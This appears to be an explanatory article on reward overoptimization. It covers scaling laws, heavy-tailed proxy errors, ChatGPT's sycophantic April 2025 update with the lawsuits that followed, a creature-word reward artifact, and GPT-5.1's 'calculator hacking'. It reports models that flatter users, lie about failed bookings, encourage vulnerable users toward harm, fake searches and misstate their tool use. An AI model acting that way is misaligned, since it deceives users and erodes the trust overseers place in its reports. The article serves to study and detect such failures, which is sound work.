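Here α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. In the formula for best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance or four times the KL. With reinforcement learning, the gain is lost at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

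A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many things after the fact, but one of these was also tested on new data. Gao and his coauthors chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave higher peaks in quality and slower declines, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL distance from the original model. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend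 heavily on their training settings.

One sample question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". Among 100 answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold score's rise and fall is clear only in averages over many questions. The pothole's score also shows that the gold model is an imperfect measure of quality. The experiment measured how far small reward models depart from a large one, and any gap between the large one and human judgment is additional.

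### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiment left a practical question open. More comparisons allow more optimization, but the researchers found no clean rule for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

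√min(log M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the best possible result is to find the best of those 2M. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random answers is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Separately, a KL budget of K can raise quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. A developer should therefore let K grow at the same rate as log M. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one optimizes the proxy harder without any more information about quality.

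The test of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n as high as 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, plain log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. Because the first two fits were so close, the exact form is less certain than the finding that peak quality rises slowly with M. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

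Collecting more feedback is therefore a slow way to fix overoptimization. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Still, developers no longer have to find the stopping point entirely by trial and error. The theorem only sets an upper limit on the gain, and doesn't establish whether quality levels off or falls once the budget is too large. As in 2022, a reward model took the place of people, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished answers without retraining the language model that wrote them.

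### When extreme scores are cheap

All of this assumes that a small KL divergence from the original model prevents the model from exploiting errors in the proxy score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that it may not. The paper treats the proxy score as the sum of the true value and an error, and whether the KL penalty works depends on how often the original model's answers have extremely large errors.

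An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. More precisely, the probability that the error exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) as t grows, for every positive number a.

Suppose the scores of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed and average zero. Pick a high threshold t, and call the original probability of a score above it p(t). Now change the model so that it gives such answers with probability c/t, where c is any fixed number, and otherwise behaves as before. Each of these answers scores more than t, so together they raise the average score by about (c/t) × t = c or more. The KL cost is approximately

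(c/t) × log[(c/t)/p(t)],

which is less than (c/t) × log(1/p(t)) once t is larger than c. With a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. Since c can be as large as anyone likes, the model can earn an unlimited average score for practically no KL.

A model whose KL divergence from the original is near zero gives nearly the same answers as the original nearly all the time. Its average true value therefore stays close to where it started, as long as true value is not itself heavy-tailed.

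The next table shows this for c = 10 and two kinds of error. The chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for the power law and e^(−t) for the exponential.

| Threshold t | How often the model gives such answers | KL cost, power law | KL cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

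The trick fails with the exponential error because extreme scores are so rare to begin with that making them more common incurs a large penalty. Adding 10 to the average incurs a penalty of at least 7.6. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed in this sense and independent of true value, true value keeps growing as the penalty is relaxed, without limit if there are always better answers to find.

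A tester who read 1,000 answers from the model in the last row of the table would have a 99% chance of seeing none of the strange answers that account for the entire rise in the model's score.

Like the theorem on hackable proxies, this one doesn't show that training will find such policies. Capping the reward rules them out, but a cap can also do harm. Kwa and his coauthors give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Profits and losses in finance really are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a capped reward has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

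To see which case applies in practice, they examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random word fragments and some written by a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous plot for the larger model on random text. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails.

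If reward models have light-tailed errors, it is unclear why quality fell in the 2022 experiment. The errors in OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than those in the open ones. Kwa and his coauthors think it more likely that the errors weren't independent of quality, and that the answers with the most inflated scores also tended to be worse.

### Which errors make quality fall

An imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily reduce quality. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a reward model which adds the same amount to every answer's true score gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly. Best-of-n would therefore choose the same answers as with a perfect reward model.

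Random noise is less harmful than it sounds, too. Suppose true value and error are independent and both follow bell curves. Gao and his coauthors show that an answer scoring s points above average then has an expected true value of

s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

points above average, where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of every extra point is real and half is luck. Quality lags behind the score, but a higher score always means higher expected quality.

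Quality falls when the proxy's errors put bad answers at the top of the ranking. As n grows, best-of-n becomes more likely to return the highest-scoring answer the model can produce, so average quality approaches the quality of that answer. In the three-answer example, lowering the bad answer's score from 0.64 to 0.61 moves it just below the good one. Its score is still far too high, but average quality now rises steadily toward 0.9. Gao and his coauthors attribute the decline in their own experiment mainly to patterns that hold for ordinary answers but break down for extreme ones. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model will keep giving higher scores for length long after added length stops improving the answer.

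Overrated answers take longer to lower quality when the model rarely produces them. Wahi works through a case with five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31 before any selection. The first proxy overrates two poor outputs that the model rarely produces, and average quality rises to 0.68 at n = 8 before falling toward 0.10. The second proxy's worst error is to overrate the most common output, which is worthless, and quality drops to 0.18 at n = 2. A quick trial with n = 2 would therefore expose the second proxy's error, but with the first proxy it would show an improvement from 0.31 to 0.48.

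Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve throughout, or fall first and recover later. Quality can also stay flat while the score rises. In a commercial system that Wahi describes, automatically revising a model's instructions raised the share of its explanations approved by an AI judge from 23% to 80%. The revision had added vocabulary that the judge favored, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

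### A legal model that stopped answering

In a recent experiment, quality began to fall almost at once. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. They tested the model on 84 other questions early in training.

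| Training step | Average proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

By the end of training, at step 476, the model cited about ten times as many cases per answer as at the start. On a larger set of 320 questions, its accuracy had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072. The KL penalty used in training didn't prevent this.

The model's accuracy of 0.072 on yes-or-no questions was far worse than guessing because it had mostly stopped giving an answer. The instructions asked for a final line with "Yes" or "No", which 90% of responses had before training and only 11% had afterward. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. The responses grew until they reached it, and the last line was probably often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell how much of the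 collapse is due to this and how much to a learned habit of not committing to an answer. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but the 66% is based on only about 35 answers.

This is weaker evidence than the 2022 experiment because it comes from a single training run, and the early drop from 0.500 to 0.333 amounts to 14 questions. The model also started out no better than chance. The reward was a poor proxy, since anyone who read a handful of the responses would have noticed that the answers were missing.

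Automatic monitoring did worse than a human reader would have. The two researchers had designed a separate score to detect responses that looked more lawyerly than they were. It depended almost entirely on length, which training was already increasing, so it rose nearly to its maximum for almost every response and no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They also checked whether the citations had a plausible form, though only a legal database can show whether a case exists. All 12 case names that their program extracted from the trained model's responses passed, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times and which they suspect the model had memorized as a pattern.

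## Two errors in ChatGPT's rewards that passed testing

Flawed rewards have also affected ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the rewards it used to train ChatGPT. Some of its testers sensed that something was wrong with the new version, but OpenAI released it because the measurements looked good. In a second error, a reward for a playful writing style made ChatGPT mention goblins too often. This did almost no harm, but OpenAI went through several versions of the model before it found the cause.

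### A reward based on users' clicks

OpenAI often revises ChatGPT's models. It first trains a model to imitate good responses written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. Some rewards reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight of each reward affects how the finished model behaves.

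In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were a reasonable proxy for answer quality because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI noted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been restraining sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

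The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and gave the model newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can still combine badly. Suppose the existing rewards give a candid answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 1.2 points toward flattery. The candid answer still scores 1.8 points higher with any one change and 0.6 points higher with any two. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher, and reinforcement learning begins to favor it.

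OpenAI offered its explanation a week after the launch, as an early assessment, and gave no weights. It also had some evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but no evidence that memory did so in general.

### What each check measured

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The April version generally did well on these offline evaluations, including the ones about behavior, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model could launch measured sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company was also researching emotional reliance but had not yet turned that research into a launch test.

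A separate set of safety evaluations could block a release. These focused on malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack, and also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Neither category includes telling a well-meaning user that a bad plan is brilliant.

OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that this version was called "HH" internally and won because users came back more often. Daily and weekly return rates had reportedly become the main measures of ChatGPT's success.

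Good results in the A/B test were weaker evidence than they seemed. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. If flattery raises approval, it raises both the training reward and the test score. Sahoo and Shenk's monitoring score had the same defect, because both it and the reward depended on length.

The remaining check was a round of informal conversations with the model, which OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks". OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary, however, the team responsible for the model's behavior found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, managers gave more weight to the numbers than to a warning from experienced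 people.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call", but that choice was easier to defend beforehand. A handful of testers can be wrong about what millions of people want, and a company that let every vague misgiving stop a release would release very little. Still, the testers were the only ones who judged the model without relying on users' approval.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it on Friday. The company expected users to notice little difference, so it made no announcement. ChatGPT then began flattering people, encouraging their anger and urging impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that ChatGPT endorsed delusional statements.

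By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from early usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with advice that people regret within a few weeks, but it would help less with users who have grown dependent on the chatbot and remain satisfied with it.

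In its later account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

ChatGPT's flattery probably began before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said they had had incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them. Restoring the earlier version therefore removed the worst of the flattery, but perhaps not all of it.

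### How average approval can hide harm to a few

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the approval rate among 98% of its users by 1 percentage point, but serves the other 2% so badly that their approval falls by 20 points. The overall change is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58 points,

so the new version wins the A/B test.

The unhappy users in this example complain, but flattery can also harm people who enjoy it. Someone who asks about a hopeless business idea may click thumbs-up on an answer that praises it, then lose their savings on the business a year later. The click still counts in the answer's favor because the loss never enters the data.

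Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on this kind of approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

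In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model reported it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of traveling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real traveler would have given the good rating right away and found out at the airport that there was no booking.

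In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist and described a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would do this, since many people in therapy value an uncomfortable truth, so they reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement to 2%. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by the personal background in their messages, even when that background didn't mention gullibility.

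Training can respond to such a small group, even though an A/B test can easily miss it, because training works on individual conversations. Suppose most users give sound advice an average rating of 0.8 and encouragement 0, while the vulnerable 2% give sound advice 0.5 and encouragement 1. If everyone gets sound advice, the average rating is 0.794. If the vulnerable users get encouragement and everyone else gets sound advice, the average is 0.804. A test of overall approval would barely register the difference, and would show it as an improvement. But in conversations with vulnerable users, encouragement is rated twice as high as sound advice, so training reinforces it there.

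Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the change. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on them than the original, presumably because they included few users like those it targeted. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's benchmark scores but barely reduced its harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

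Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better. But in the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings and not from using the subtler tactic of talking users out of them. In the therapy setting, the model learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

The experiments used simulated users in conversations of one or two exchanges. The experimenters decided which users would reward bad advice, so the results can't show how many real people do. A version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters developed similar behavior, so the problem wasn't limited to one small model. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with real people, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated them on factual and coding questions.

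After the April update, GPT-4o flattered users in general, and there is no evidence that it learned to single out vulnerable ones. OpenAI noticed within three days partly because the flattery was widespread. A model that flattered only one user in 50 might have stayed in use much longer.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a later study, used real ratings. It examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that had "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude's replies risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, and the pattern was consistent across topics, so the simulated users of 2024 weren't entirely unrealistic. However, the data include only people who click a rating button, and a high rating doesn't show that the conversation did any harm.

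### How many users are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The German technology site heise assumed 800 million weekly users in *ChatGPT*, its report on the estimates. The table uses that figure to convert the shares into numbers of people.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
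|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added together. The numbers also don't measure harm by ChatGPT, since any population this large includes many people in distress. The estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. If its detection system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 healthy users, false alarms would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% in the first row.

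An A/B test can reveal little about these users because they are so rare. In a group of 10,000 people, roughly seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version turned all seven from approving to disapproving, overall approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points. When about half of users approve, chance alone typically moves the rate in a group of that size by half a point. Each version would need about 4 million users for such a small drop to stand out from chance.

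Testing the rare situations separately takes far fewer conversations. OpenAI collected more than 1,000 mental-health conversations in which a model was likely to respond badly. By its automatic grading, 92% of a new GPT-5 model's responses were acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, and even clinicians who rated such responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But a 65-point gap is large enough to notice despite these limits. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

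An improvement can also leave average approval unchanged. In 2026, OpenAI tested safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. A company that kept only changes users preferred would have had no reason to keep the summaries.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

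On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a state court. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data and to the behavior of its autonomous agents.

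In their lawsuit against OpenAI, the states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

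OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It told reporters that ChatGPT gives teenagers extra safeguards against self-harm and violent content, that teenage users spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it, and that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. The lawsuits are mostly about rare cases, which averages can hide, though OpenAI's figures may well be right.

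OpenAI admitted in 2025 that the April update was sycophantic, that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, and that it had launched the update despite testers' doubts. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, quotes the admission in its complaint, according to PPC Land. The states still have to prove that OpenAI misled the public and that ChatGPT caused the harms they describe.

The two sides also disagree about intent. The Florida Attorney General's complaint calls sycophancy a design feature, meant to draw users into longer conversations that supply training data and lead to paid subscriptions. It cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who examined one user's long exchange with ChatGPT and found agreement in 86% of the chatbot's messages and flattery in 91%. OpenAI says the flattery of April 2025 was an unintended result of combining several changes, only one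 of which it described as a new reward. High rates of flattery fit either explanation, because a reward based on approval can produce them whether or not anyone wanted them.

Much of the alleged harm can't have come from the April update, which was in use for only a few days. Florida's case includes a shooting at Florida State University, which the Florida Attorney General dates to April 17, 2025, a week before the rollout, and two killings in 2026, long after the rollback. Its complaints about bad tax advice and invented court cases have little to do with flattery. Seven private lawsuits from November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). That allegation concerns the model's original release in May 2024.

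The cost to OpenAI is hard to predict. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the technology newsletter Platformer, compares the suits with one against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that led to a settlement of up to $18 billion. The eight states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They have also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that such AI is aligned with human values.

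Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, that the people harmed were in crisis before they used it, and that the company has since added strong protections. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that a group of 42 states is investigating OpenAI and has subpoenaed records on engagement and sycophancy. OpenAI says it is cooperating.

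### Where the goblins came from

The creature metaphors came from a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be an enthusiastic mentor who used playful language to undercut pretension. During training, OpenAI rewarded responses that suited this personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how that reward also favored metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

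OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, which also developed a rare reward hack involving a calculator. Users had complained that the new model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include the word in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still uncommon enough that nobody was particularly alarmed.

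With GPT-5.4, a few months later, users and staff noticed a larger increase. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it. If the habit had simply come from an internet trend, it should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

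The Nerdy instructions didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses with those words. Mentioning goblins was presumably an easy way to sound playful, and training reinforced it.

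This didn't explain why goblins also appeared when users hadn't chosen Nerdy, since OpenAI applied the reward only to that personality. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The habit had apparently spread from one setting to the other. OpenAI inferred this from two rates that rose together, and training the same model again without the reward would be a stronger test.

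The habit then spread further because OpenAI trains models partly on responses that earlier models wrote. A playful response that mentioned a goblin could earn a high reward, enter the next set of training examples and make later models more likely to mention goblins, even without further reward. When OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins. It also found unusually many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

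OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. In Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the new model to avoid them.

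Small increases in a rare habit can add up without attracting attention. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses, and each new model uses it 2.75 times as often as the last, the increase OpenAI measured for "goblin" after GPT-5.1. After three new models, the word appears in about 1 of every 480 responses. The largest increase is only 0.13 percentage points, so a team that compares each model only with the one before it could easily approve all three.

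In this case, no test score dropped and no training measurement spiked. OpenAI could investigate the habit because it involved a few unusual words, which the company could count in old responses and search for in its training data. A model could gradually become more willing to agree with people in the same way, but there is no single word to search for.

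## A rare reward hack in GPT-5.1 and attempts to predict such behavior

GPT-5.1, the model in which OpenAI first measured the goblins, also sometimes used ChatGPT's web browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had run a search. Word counts would not have revealed this habit, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls "calculator hacking" and classes as a form of reward hacking. The arithmetic may well have been right, but a user who thinks the model has checked a source will trust the answer more than they should.

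Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that GPT-5.1 "learned to invoke search superficially". Rewarding the model for using the search tool, without checking whether the search had found anything, could have taught it to do this.

Calculator hacking was rare in later models but less so in GPT-5.1, where its rate was the highest OpenAI found for any misaligned behavior in its study of the GPT-5 series. In the same study, GPT-5.4 stated things that its own reasoning had marked as untrue in 322 of every 100,000 responses, so calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was presumably more common than 1 response in 310. A rough ceiling is 7.7% of ordinary traffic, the rate that OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives for all deception by GPT-5.1, including reward hacking. Nobody was looking for calculator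 hacking, though at 1 in 310 a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would have contained about three cases.

OpenAI wasn't tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025. In December, its researchers published the list of misaligned behaviors that their 2026 study later refined, so they probably noticed the hack within a few weeks of the launch. By then OpenAI was also releasing GPT-5.2, which had a calculator hacking rate of only 11 per 100,000.

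### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Before a launch, OpenAI runs tests meant to provoke particular failures, and the results can be a poor guide to ordinary use. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, deception in ordinary traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. But when OpenAI asked questions about images and left the images out, the share of questions the model answered anyway rose from 34% to 89%. OpenAI traced part of this increase to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left the model no way to say that it couldn't see an image. With looser instructions, the share still rose to 54%. In coding tasks designed to be impossible, deception rose from 18% to 26%. These weaknesses are real, but someone who saw only these tests would have expected deception in ordinary use to rise.

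A method called deployment simulation starts from ordinary use instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it. (Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who worked on this study, also led the 2024 experiments on models that manipulate gullible users.)

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They remove identifying details, keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
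2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and settle the instructions for a grader, another language model that labels each reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that behavior.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

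Because the researchers settle the grader's instructions before the release, they can't adjust the definition of a lie afterward to fit the forecast.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests. It gave that label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Some of the real conversations came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

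Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 "would have surfaced" calculator hacking before release. They ran it in hindsight, and call it limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior. OpenAI wouldn't have needed recent conversations to find the hack. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5.1 misused its browser at a similar rate to the one in actual use, so the hack evidently didn't depend on any new way of using ChatGPT.

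### A contest with simpler forecasts

The study covered the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It included 20 categories of misbehavior, from hate speech to false claims of having finished a task. The first two forecasts were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions before the launch and revised them afterward to make the simulation more realistic, but they fixed the final version before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

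They first compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models misbehaved in them. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, so there were 27 rates to predict over three launches. Thirteen of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

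Part of that gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions. The challenging prompts had produced no extremism failures in any model, so the prediction was no change. Without that category, the simulation gets 9 of 10 predictions right and the challenging prompts get 7. The simulation's correct predictions on extremism also rest on very little data, since the simulated rates were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000, or a few replies in a sample of 200,000.

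An even simpler forecast, which assumes that each behavior will be as common in the new model as in the last one, was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis (H1) that the simulation would do better than this forecast across all 20 categories of GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, so a confident underestimate was penalized heavily. The simulation scored better in 11 categories but worse on average. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so H1 failed.

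The simulation at first appeared slightly better than the simple forecast. The researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was. The simulation lost its lead when they corrected the mistake.

| Behavior, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
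| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. Nobody could have learned this from GPT-5.2's record. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast across all three launches was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. A developer can't choose the better forecast for each category, however, because it doesn't know before the launch which ones will change that much.

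### Why the calculator forecast was 21 times too low

The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of the 20. It implied that the behavior had nearly disappeared in GPT-5.4, but the rate had tripled.

A simulation like this can give the wrong rate if users send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one, or if the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then took conversations users had had with it and replayed them with the same model. These messages were ones users had actually sent to GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment.

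Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. A hack involving a browser tool would plausibly be sensitive to such differences. OpenAI can also run the same check before a launch, by using the current model to replay its own conversations.

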